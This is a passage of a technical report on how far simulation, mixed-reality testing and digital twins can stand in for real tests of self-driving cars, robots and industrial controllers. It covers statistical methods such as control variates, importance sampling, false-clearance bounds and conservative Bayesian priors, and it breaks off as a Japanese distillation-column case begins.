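The fully simulated tests varied less than real runs. Connecting a real car to the simulation made the motion more realistic but not the sensor data. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests on every measure and was the only one of the three substitutes that reproduced the real failures. Differences in sensing affected the car's behaviour more than differences in steering and motion did.

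In mixed-reality tests, the real camera captures glare, shadows and odd reflections even if no programmer thought of them, and only the added obstacle has to be modelled. We would expect this advantage from Roush's argument about experiments. The company with the pedestrian crossings would drive a real car on an empty street while software draws a child into its camera image. But if the drawn child is easier to detect than a real one, the test could still produce a false clearance.

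### Running one system in several simulators

*Two is Better Than One*, by Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), cites an earlier comparison in which tests of a pedestrian-detection system gave inconsistent safety violations in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A company that used only one of them would not have known that its results depended on the choice of simulator.

Biagiola and colleagues tried to make use of such disagreements. They generated thousands of winding roads and had lane-keeping networks drive them in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which use different physics. They grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their bends and calculated how often the car left the lane in each group. They then multiplied the two simulators' failure rates, so a group scored high only if the car often failed in both.

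The results were then compared with those from a third simulator, a digital twin of the small car. In one group of roads with three bends, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG or the twin, and the combined score correctly excluded Udacity's false alarm. For four of six versions of the driving networks, the combined score correlated better with the twin's failure rates than either simulator alone did. For one of the other two, it correlated worse than both.

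This result modestly supports using two simulators, but it doesn't show that the pair predicts physical results, because the twin was itself a simulator and no physical car drove the test roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues' list of open research questions includes when several simulators together predict real results better than one.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates is also the wrong rule for a safety claim. If a car fails a type of crossing in 80% of runs in one simulator and 10% in the other, the combined score is only 8%. The rule suits engineers who want to use their limited track time on failures that are very likely real, but a company trying to show that its car is safe should worry more about missing real failures. It could treat a failure in either simulator as unresolved until it is tested physically, and accept more false alarms.

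### Checking predictions on public roads

*Sim2Val* (2025) compared simulated driving with on-road tests of full-size vehicles in traffic. Researchers selected events such as junctions, bends and stops from the road tests. For each event, they replayed two seconds of the recorded drive and then let the driving software control a simulated car for eight seconds. Measures such as the car's position in its lane and its distance from the nearest road user correlated highly with those from the real drive.

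High correlation is useful for estimating average performance, but simulated and real tests can still disagree on whether the car passes a particular case. If the simulated car always stayed exactly one metre further from other people than the real car did, the two sets of distances would correlate perfectly. Yet every case in which that metre made the difference between a near miss and a collision would still pass in simulation.

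In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car to predict whether it would have avoided the crash. When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, the simulated car avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

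The perfect score on the 52 crashes is less impressive than it looks, because many fatal crashes begin with someone speeding, running a red light or driving drunk, and a car that follows the rules never creates those situations. The 39 other cases test the software harder. But human crashes do not include those that only an automated car would cause, for instance by misreading an unusual object that any person would recognize.

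Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, which the company described in 2022, use a more demanding comparison. Engineers stage conflicts in simulation and on a track and compare the car with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the reconstructed fatal crashes that someone else had started, and the Waymo software avoided 75%. Lambertenghi and colleagues credit the method with connecting its scenarios and pass criteria to a defined objective, which many simulated tests lack.

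Later crash data agree in direction with these predictions. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. One fatal crash also resembled the cases that the simulated car could not prevent. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died.

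The record supports the simulations, since a higher crash rate than human drivers have would have cast serious doubt on them. But it is a weak test of the simulator's accuracy. Waymo had predicted what would happen in particular reconstructed crashes, not how many crashes to expect per million miles. A simulator that exaggerated the car's braking could also have led to the broad expectation that the cars would crash less often than human drivers. By 2025 the company was also using newer software and driving in several cities, so the record does not test the version that Scanlon and colleagues simulated.

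The prediction about fatal crashes is even harder to check. At the national rate used earlier, 56.7 million miles of human driving would lead to only about 0.6 deaths on average, so it remains much less certain than the result for injuries.

A company could test its simulations more rigorously by publishing, before it enters a new city, the number of crashes of each type that they predict for the first ten million miles. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with the actual crashes. If the forecast was too low for one type of crash, that would show where the simulator was wrong.

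### Do billions of simulated miles prove anything?

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award in computing, thinks developers have no scientific method for proving robotaxis safe. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (Xiao, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), he dismissed American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. He thinks simulated miles count as evidence only if developers relate them to real driving and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

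Sifakis's deeper objection is that nobody has managed to establish criteria for deciding when a self-driving car has been tested in every kind of dangerous situation, though such criteria are well developed for conventional software. Without them, he argues, there is no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe.

He also points out that engineers can verify each kind of manoeuvre separately, but must then verify combinations of them. A self-driving car performs about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, which allow 3,375 sequences of three before anyone varies the weather or adds a pedestrian.

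Sifakis has an interest in the debate because he has advised the Chinese robotaxi company Caocao since June 2026. But his point about mileage is right, since a billion miles on an empty simulated motorway would not show how a car responds to children running into the road. He may expect too much of test coverage, though, if he wants proof that the tests include every dangerous situation. Even for ordinary software, running every line of a program in tests does not show that it has no faults.

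Scenario-based testing offers the best answer so far. Its supporters drop the mileage total and ask how often each kind of situation occurs and how well the car handles it. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how this works. Engineers collect scenarios from everyday driving, accident records and expert knowledge until they cover the operational design domain. For each scenario, they multiply three quantities and then add up the results:

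risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often it occurs × chance of a crash × severity of the crash).

Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van once every 1,000 km, and simulations give a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting them. This scenario would add an average of one collision every 100 million km. Because the frequency comes from real traffic, the method meets Sifakis's demand that developers connect simulation to real driving.

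Scenario-based testing covers real driving only in part, because a scenario that nobody has collected is left out of the result, however dangerous it is. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite", and they count choosing a set that adequately covers the operational design domain among the largest challenges. They propose linking databases from different countries and organisations, so that a rare event recorded in one place becomes available to everyone, and measuring how complete the combined set is.

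Statisticians can estimate how often vehicles will meet types of encounter that engineers have not yet recorded. If engineers record 10,000 encounters at random, and 20 of them are each the only example of their type, then roughly 0.2% of future encounters on similar roads will be of a new type. Developers can make this estimate without listing everything that could happen. But the figure depends on how finely they divide encounters into types, and it doesn't show how dangerous the unseen ones are.

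Researchers also haven't settled when to stop testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list this as an open question, along with the remaining risk and the effect of simulator errors. They use models to show that neither scenario-based testing nor counting miles is always the better method.

Simulator errors matter a great deal here because the crash probabilities are so small. In the parked van example, if just one simulated pass in 10,000 were a false clearance, the real chance of a collision would be about 11 times the simulated one. None of the paired experiments described above had nearly enough runs to detect a false clearance rate that low.

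## How can simulated and real tests be combined into one estimate?

A company with 100 real street crossings and 10,000 simulated ones can use both to estimate how its agent performs on real streets. If it also runs the 100 real crossings in simulation, it can learn how the simulator errs, and then use the other simulated runs to make that estimate more precise.

Suppose the company wants to know how much room its car leaves, on average, when it stops for a pedestrian. In 100 real crossings, drawn at random from those the car will meet, the average is 5.0 metres. In simulations of the same crossings, the average is 5.6 metres, so the simulator overestimates the room by 0.6 metres. The company then simulates 10,000 more crossings, drawn in the same way, and the average is only 5.2 metres. The first 100 must have been easier than usual by chance, because their simulated average was 0.4 metres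 higher. The company therefore lowers its real figure from 5.0 to about 4.6 metres. The simulator's overestimate cancels out because it raises both simulated averages equally.

### How many real tests is a simulator worth?

Statisticians call a simulated result used in this way a control variate. The general formula is

estimate = F̄ − β(Ḡ − Ḡ′).

Here F̄ is the average of n real results, Ḡ is the simulated average for the same n tests, and Ḡ′ is the average of k further simulated runs. The factor β, which was 1 in the example, sets how much of the difference between the two simulated averages to apply to the real average.

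If k is so large that Ḡ′ is practically exact, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the n pairs, and the variance of the estimate is

(σF² − 2βρσFσG + β²σG²) / n.

The standard deviations σF and σG measure how widely the real and simulated results vary. The correlation ρ is 0 if the two have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The variance is smallest when β = ρσF/σG, and substituting this value leaves

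(1 − ρ²) × σF²/n.

Since σF²/n is the variance of the real tests alone, the benefit depends entirely on the correlation.

| Correlation between paired results | Variance that remains | 100 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 101 real tests |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 real tests |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 real tests |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 real tests |
| 0.99 | 2% | about 5,000 real tests |

With n pairs and only k further simulated runs, ρ² in the formula is multiplied by k/(k + n). At a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 further runs make 100 pairs as informative as 379 real tests, and 10,000 make them as informative as 505. Running more simulations beyond that adds very little.

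A high correlation between simulated and real results is much easier to reach for distances than for pass/fail verdicts. Suppose the real car fails 1% of crossings, and the simulator correctly predicts half of these failures and raises the same number of false alarms. The two verdicts agree 99% of the time, but their correlation is only about 0.5, so adding the simulator improves the estimate about as much as running a third more real tests.

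### What Sim2Val measured

In *Sim2Val*, Rachel Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, derived these formulas and applied them to the paired drives described earlier. At junctions, adding 781 further simulated events to 138 paired ones cut the variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle by 83% and lowered the estimate by 9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision. On bends, adding 423 further simulated runs to 75 pairs cut the variance of the same measure by 70%.

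The correlation at junctions was 0.995, so with unlimited simulated runs each pair would have been as informative as about 100 real tests. The team had only 781 further runs, which reduced that figure to about six. Simulated runs also require some real driving, because the simulator rebuilds each scene from a recorded drive. The correlation is probably less impressive than it looks, because the real and simulated versions of an event begin from the same recorded scene, and the distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on where the other vehicles are.

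A test with a four-legged robot went less well. The team commanded it to walk at various speeds and measured how far its actual speed differed from the commanded speed over two seconds. Across 200 pairs of real and simulated tests, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. The team then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the final variance was only about 6% lower than that of the 200 real tests alone, a reduction that a dozen more real tests would have matched. *Sim2Val* reports a saving of 38% of real tests, but this figure doesn't account for the 50 pairs used in training.

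The same technique worked better in a comparison of open-loop simulation with more compute-intensive closed-loop simulation, where the team could also train a model on data from other types of scene. For one type of scene, the basic method reduced the number of closed-loop runs needed from 715 to 350, and the trained model reduced it to 303.

Luo and colleagues name two limits of these formulas that matter for safety. The formulas assume that every test is a random draw from deployment conditions, but developers tend to collect interesting or dangerous cases. The formulas also estimate average performance, which can be good even when the car performs badly in a few situations.

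### A guarantee for small samples

With only a few dozen pairs, engineers have to estimate the variance from the same small sample as everything else, and they may estimate it too low. Prediction-powered inference is a related method that can avoid this problem. Statisticians designed it for cases where experts have labelled a few items and a machine has predicted labels for many more, as when astronomers classify galaxies from images. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, put simulated results in the place of the machine's predictions. Their method, SureSim, adds two averages:

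estimate = average of (real − simulated) over the pairs + average of all simulated results.

This is essentially the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1. The difference is in the confidence interval, which needs no estimate of the true variance and holds for any number of pairs.

The team tested the method on a robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it correctly, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchenware, and made 3D models of them from photographs. The first control program had learned the task only with a tomato. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By the team's calculation, this reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%.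 For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%, and the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulations.

When the team limited the second program to three starting positions that it handled well, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. With β fixed at 1, a poor simulator can even make the estimate worse. If simulated and real results have the same variance, adding the simulator reduces the estimate's variance only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

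The interval is guaranteed to contain the true average with the stated confidence, however inaccurate the simulator is, if the scores have known upper and lower limits, all the test conditions are independent draws from the same population, and engineers choose at random which of them to test for real. The experiment only roughly met the second requirement because its extra virtual objects came from a public library. Badithela and colleagues explain that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. A car company would break the same requirement if its paired real and simulated crossings came from a dry summer but its additional simulated crossings came from the whole year.

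The team also tried the control-variate method from Sim2Val, treating one simulator setting as "reality" so they could check the answer. Their results suggest that the method's intervals can miss the true average more often as engineers add simulated runs. A company that quotes a confidence level in a safety case should therefore prefer the stricter intervals, even though they save less testing.

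### Making rare events common

Collisions are rare, so measuring their rate by random sampling requires many tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a failure affecting one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to appear even once, and that engineers who find it still don't know its rate.

Importance sampling deals with this by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving their results less weight. Suppose a child runs into the road in one crossing in 10,000, and the simulated car hits 1% of these children and nobody else. Its collision rate is one per million crossings. If the company draws 100,000 crossings as they occur in traffic, only about ten will include a running child, and it has a 90% chance of seeing no collision.

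If the company instead puts a running child into half of the 100,000 crossings, about 500 will end in a collision. Each collision then gets the weight

frequency in traffic / frequency in the test = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

The estimated rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 100,000, or one per million, with a standard error of about 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need around 500 million runs to be as precise.

In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used this idea to accelerate driving tests. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves at critical moments, ran a real car on test tracks among these virtual vehicles, and weighted the results to reflect normal traffic. They reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than waiting for such events to happen naturally. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) called such techniques imperative in software-in-the-loop tests, because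 millions of runs take too long even on large computing clusters. Besides importance sampling, it recommends splitting, in which engineers copy the runs that come closest to an accident and continue each copy separately.

Each weight is a ratio of two frequencies, so it corrects only for how often engineers sampled a situation. Suppose the simulated camera detects running children too early, and a real car would hit 5% of them instead of 1%. The real rate is then five collisions per million crossings, but the calculation still gives one per million, with the same small standard error. Wrong traffic data would also bias the estimate. If children actually run out in one crossing in 2,000, the weight is five times too small. And if the company never includes a child on a scooter in the test, the estimate will leave out those collisions whatever the weights are.

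Engineers can avoid errors in the simulated outcome by running the weighted tests in the real world. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes this as the usual practice in robotics, where the simulator mainly helps researchers choose which conditions to test more often. A poor simulator then wastes some tests but doesn't distort their results.

Mahboob and colleagues propose another way to use an inaccurate simulator. Before each real test, their algorithm uses a bank of randomized simulators to predict whether the result will be above or below the average so far, and places a notional bet on the prediction. Results with larger bets count for more in the final average. This weighting can introduce a bias, and they prove that the method improves on a plain average only when the reduction in variance is larger than the square of that bias. The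 method is therefore attractive for comparing robots on a small budget, but harder to defend in a safety case, where a reviewer will want to know the direction of the bias.

### What 60 clean pairs can show

Statistical methods cannot make up for a shortage of real tests when the company needs to rule out rare errors in the simulator. What it has to limit is the chance that a simulated pass is a false clearance, which Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call the false clearance risk. Suppose the company picks 60 crossings at random from those that the simulated car passed, and the real car passes all of them. If the true risk is r, the probability of this happening is (1 − r)⁶⁰. That probability is 5% when

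r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the false clearance rate is below 4.9%. At that rate, about 490 of the 10,000 clean simulated crossings would have ended in a collision on the street.

| Paired passes, none of them false | Upper limit on the false clearance rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

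The zero-failure calculation used earlier for road miles would give the company the same limits from the same number of failure-free real tests, without any simulator. Ten million more simulated passes would not lower those limits. Control variates don't help either, because if neither the real nor the simulated car fails, there is no correlation to calculate. To claim a lower failure rate than the real tests alone allow, the company needs some other reason to trust the simulator, such as separate measurements of the brakes and cameras.

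False clearance rates can be well above zero even in simple tasks. Zhan and colleagues studied AI agents that control household devices, and paired simulated commands to smart lights with camera recordings of real ones. The simulator passed all 240 trials, but the recordings showed failures in 42, each lasting less than a second, for a false clearance rate of 17.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 13% to 23%). The simulator gave no false clearances for the claim that the light ends up in the right state, because the failures had disappeared by the time the lights settled.

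They warn that repeated trials in one home are not independent evidence about other homes. Similarly, the company learns less from 60 passes on one track in one week than from 60 crossings sampled from a whole city, although the formula gives 4.9% for both.

Sorting the pairs by type can make them more useful. Zhan and colleagues calculated separate false clearance rates by requirement, kind of action and chain of devices. They fixed these rates in advance and used them to predict failures in a physical setup they had not yet measured, where a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all eleven test sessions, the predictions beat a baseline that ignored these distinctions. A driving company could keep separate counts for dry and wet roads, though each count would then include fewer pairs.

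A large simulated sample can make an agent's real-world failure rate seem more certain than it is. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, 500 scenarios on real roads produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. The engineers improve their simulator until its rate is close enough to the real one, then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval applies only to the simulator's rate. The 500 real scenarios alone give an interval from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The problem is worse for rare failures, because a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that also shows none will seem to match it.

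### Counting what engineers already believe

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that some systems need failure rates so low that testing alone can't demonstrate them. A company would have to add other evidence, such as proof that parts of the design are correct. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence through a prior, which expresses what engineers believe before the test. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for that much detail. When a test produces few or no failures, the details of the prior can determine the estimate.

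In conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of this line of work, engineers state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and use the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to road deaths. In its example, engineers are 90% confident before any road test that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior places the remaining 10% on a death rate just above the human one, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect.

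After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then, to a close approximation,

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(p − ε)n)).

Here θ is the prior confidence, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of p. The table shows how far the company must drive without a death to reach 95% confidence. The first and third results are from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

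| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | none |

The calculation without a prior gave 275 million miles. Engineers who are 90% confident before the road test need only a quarter of that distance, and those who are 95% confident don't need to drive at all. A few percentage points of prior confidence can replace tens of millions of miles, so a reviewer should examine the prior as closely as the road record.

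Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These subsystems need no machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The prior confidence would start from the share of similar systems, verified the same way, that later proved free of serious faults. Clean simulated runs could raise it, but only up to the 1/b limit calculated earlier. A prior confidence of 90% seems very hard to justify for today's cars, because few comparable systems have long records and even Waymo's 85% reduction in the most serious crashes is only about a sevenfold improvement.

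The method also requires far more miles than the standard calculation once people have died. After 43 deaths, a company with the same 90% prior would need about 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20% below the human rate, compared with 5 billion under the standard calculation.

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that moves from one city to another. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A. If the engineers are certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further miles there. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. At 80% confidence, more driving in city A hardly helps. By the same formula, a billion miles there without a death would still leave about 167 million to drive in city B.

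In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues propose applying this kind of reasoning to simulation, with the simulator replacing city A and the street replacing city B. The company would need strong evidence that its car fails no more often on the street than in simulation. If it were only 80% sure of that, it would still have to do nearly all of the real driving, even after a billion simulated miles.

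An assessment meant to be cautious can still be overconfident. The least favourable prior for one question may be favourable for another, so engineers who reuse it can get a result that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that incomplete records can cause a similar problem. If a log shows that a car's safety monitor made four errors, but not whether it missed a danger or braked for no reason, an assessor who tries to read the log cautiously may still conclude that the software is safer than it is.

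### Why not just multiply by ten?

A much cruder approach is to multiply the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, such as ten, and check whether the result is still acceptable. This is easy to explain and needs no correlation or prior. But if the simulated car never fails, the result is zero whatever the factor, so the company must at least multiply the upper end of a confidence interval for the failure rate.

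The larger problem is that a simulator's misses add to the failure rate instead of multiplying it. In the earlier example of the parked van, one false clearance in 10,000 passes made the real collision rate about 11 times the simulated one. If a better version of the software hit the pedestrian in one simulated run in a million, the same share of false clearances would make the real rate about 101 times the simulated one. The correction factor therefore grows as the car appears safer in simulation, even if the simulator is just as good.

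A company could justify a factor with records showing how many times more often each earlier version failed on the road than in simulation. Without such records the factor is a guess, and guesses can differ widely. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses factors to calculate how many test kilometres a car's perception system needs, and it labels two of them ad hoc. One is a factor of 10 to 100, used because people expect automated cars to be safer than human drivers. The other is a factor of 2 to 10, used because perception accounts for only part of the risk. Together they multiply the required distance by 20 to 1,000.

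Adding a margin fits the problem better. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) takes the simulated failure rate and adds a limit on how far the real rate can exceed it. The company can get that limit from its paired tests. With 60 clean pairs, the margin would be 4.9 percentage points. That is far too large for a claim about hitting pedestrians, but a reviewer can see where it came from.

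Engineers who cannot yet test a complete car may be able to calculate a margin from tests of its parts. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measures how far each component's model differs from the real component. It then works through the system one component at a time, each time assuming the worst error consistent with the measurements, to reach an upper limit on the real failure rate. The limit is strictly an estimate, because it covers only behaviour that appears in the component tests. For example, it will not include sliding on wet leaves if nobody has tested the tyres on them.

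## When does a digital twin justify handing a process to an autonomous controller?

A controller is a program that reads sensors and sets valves or heaters. Engineers cannot move a chemical plant to a test site to try out a new controller, and experiments on the running plant can spoil product or damage equipment. But they often have years of records from that plant, and a digital twin lets them use those records to test the controller before it runs the real plant.

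### What a twin of a plant contains

A controller might hold the liquid in a tank at a target level by adjusting the inflow, which arrives through a long pipe. The tank's digital twin contains equations for how the level rises and falls, parameters such as the tank's area and the delay in the pipe, and the current state, which consists of the level and flows. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) adds "quantities of interest", the outputs on which a decision depends, such as the highest level the liquid reaches. The equations can come from physics, machine learning on plant data, or both.

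To fit the twin, engineers feed it the recorded valve positions and adjust the parameters until it reproduces the recorded levels. Once the twin is in service, software keeps correcting its state from live sensor readings. It also re-estimates the parameters from time to time, as pipes clog and equipment wears. This updating distinguishes the twin from a general simulator of such tanks.

The National Academies also require information to flow back from the twin to the plant, either automatically or through a person. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) calls a model a "digital shadow" if it receives live data but sends nothing back automatically. It cites a review in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated the return link. Some of the models described below are simulators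 that engineers built for a specific plant before a trial. They don't meet this strict definition of a digital twin, but they raise the same question about evidence.

### Validating the twin, step by step

The credibility schemes described earlier also apply to twins. Engineers who plan to test a controller on a twin usually start by fitting the twin to data from one period, such as winter, and testing it on data from another, such as summer. Splitting the data at random would make the test too easy, because almost every test minute would have a nearly identical neighbour in the fitting data. The twin should also predict accurately far ahead. Even a useless twin can predict the level a few seconds from now, because the level will hardly have changed, but a controller's mistakes may take an hour to build up.

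Next, engineers look at the pattern of the errors as well as their average size. If the twin captures how the tank responds, the remaining errors should look like sensor noise. If they follow each movement of the valve, the twin has the valve's effect or its timing wrong. The average error can still be small if the valve seldom moves. Chen and colleagues warn that a model's average prediction error may be only weakly related to how well a controller using that model keeps to its target.

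The third step is to test the controller in closed loop with the twin. The test should include sensor noise, valve limits and the controller's computation time. Engineers should repeat the test with other plausible parameter values, in case the fitted ones are wrong.

*OperAItor* (2026) shows how much a closed-loop test can leave out. AI agents ran a simulated chemical process, and a twin projected the effect of each proposed action over the next 30 minutes. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, the plant stopped less often with these projections than when the software checked only whether it could execute the action. But the twin was a matched copy of the simulated plant, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the two differ. The simulated process also paused while the agent and the checks were running, whereas a real process would continue.

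Engineers then set the limits within which the twin is valid. These limits must cover feed rates, temperatures and products, as well as how fast and how far the controller moves the valves. If operators made only small, slow adjustments during the validation period, the results are weak evidence about a controller that makes large, fast ones.

After the handover, engineers have to watch for drift, which Chen and colleagues define as a lasting statistical change from the conditions in which the model was valid. Feedback can hide drift. If the pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve further and the level stays on target, so engineers need to monitor the valve as well as the level. Live data also cover only the conditions the plant passes through, so a steady week tests the twin in a very narrow range. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*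 (2025) proposes running ordinary validation checks continuously to detect when a twin no longer matches its plant.

Automatic updates can correct drift, but they also change the model that engineers validated. If the level responds late, the software might weaken the valve in the model when the real cause is a longer delay. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate updates offline or afterwards, which does not protect a plant already running on the updated model. Chen and colleagues describe a remedy that keeps one copy of the model in service while software updates another. The updated copy takes over only after it passes tests on new data.

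### What the old controller's records leave out

A twin can match years of records and still be wrong about a new controller, because the new controller will change how the plant behaves. This problem is central to Bitmead's account of control engineering in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025). Engineers collect data in one operating environment and use them to design a controller that deliberately creates another. Bitmead therefore argues that having data that are informative for the purpose matters more than having a lot of data, and that such data are often rare and expensive.

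Sometimes the old records contain no information at all about the difference. Suppose the next reading of a process depends on the present reading y and the valve setting u:

next reading = a·y + b·u.

If the old controller always sets u = −0.5y, engineers can learn only the combination a − 0.5b from its records. A plant with a = 1 and b = 0.2 would produce the same records as one with a = 1.3 and b = 0.8, because in both the deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step. Engineers could not tell the two plants apart even with a century of these records. If a new controller sets u = −3y, the deviation in the first plant shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step, but in the second it changes sign and grows by 10%, so the process swings more and more widely.

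*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) makes the same general point, that engineers may be able to identify a parameter when they vary the input freely but not from data recorded under feedback. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) lists validation in conditions the data don't cover as an area that still needs research.

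### A delay that the old controller hides

More often the records contain some information, but so little that engineers overlook it. Let y be how far the tank's level is above its target, θ the delay in the pipe and k the gain, which is how strongly the controller reacts. At a gain of 0.15 per minute, a level 10 cm too high makes the controller cut the inflow by enough to lower the level 1.5 cm a minute. Because the change arrives late, the level follows

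dy/dt = −k·y(t − θ).

At the edge of stability, the level swings for ever without growing or shrinking, so y = sin(ωt) for some frequency ω. Putting this into the equation gives

ω cos(ωt) = −k sin(ωt − ωθ).

The two sides match if ωθ = π/2 and ω = k, so kθ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out when kθ is below that value and grow when it is above.

Suppose the delay is 1 minute in the twin but 2 minutes in the plant. At the old gain of 0.15, kθ is 0.15 in the twin and 0.3 in the plant, and both settle smoothly. The company wants a new controller with a gain of 0.9. This would raise kθ to 0.9 in the twin and 1.8 in the plant, so the plant would become unstable even though the twin stays stable. The table shows the level, in centimetres above the target, after a sudden disturbance of 10 cm.

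| Minutes | Old gain, twin | Old gain, plant | New gain, twin | New gain, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | −13.0 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −25.0 |

At the old gain, the twin and the plant never differ by more than 1.5 cm. Everyday disturbances are smaller, perhaps 1 cm, and produce a difference of at most 1.5 mm, which ripples on the surface could easily hide. An engineer who compared the two over several years might reasonably conclude that the twin is excellent.

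The plant's stable record at the old gain shows only that the delay is no more than 10.5 minutes, but stability at the new gain requires a delay below 1.75 minutes. Singh and colleagues propose that a deployment claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. The claim that the new controller is stable therefore depends on how well engineers know the delay, however well the twin predicts temperatures and energy use.

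In this simple case they could measure it by increasing the inflow slightly and timing the response. For more complex plants, *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proposes adding a small probing signal to the plant's input while limiting how much it disturbs the output. It also notes that ordinary feedback data can sometimes be informative enough, depending on the controller and the delays. But a small signal may not reveal problems that appear only with large movements, such as a valve that sticks or reaches its limit.

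Engineers can also raise the gain in stages and compare the plant's response at each stage with the twin's prediction. At a gain of 0.45, the twin predicts that after a 10 cm disturbance the level will dip about a millimetre below the target before settling. In the real plant, the level would dip 4 cm below the target. The plant would still be stable, so the engineers would discover the twin's error while the controller could still bring the level back.

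### A distillation column in Japan

The best-documented handover in the chemical industry took place at a plant of JSR, now ENEOS Materials, in Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had failed to do this. JSR and the automation company Yokogawa replaced the manual adjustments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score.

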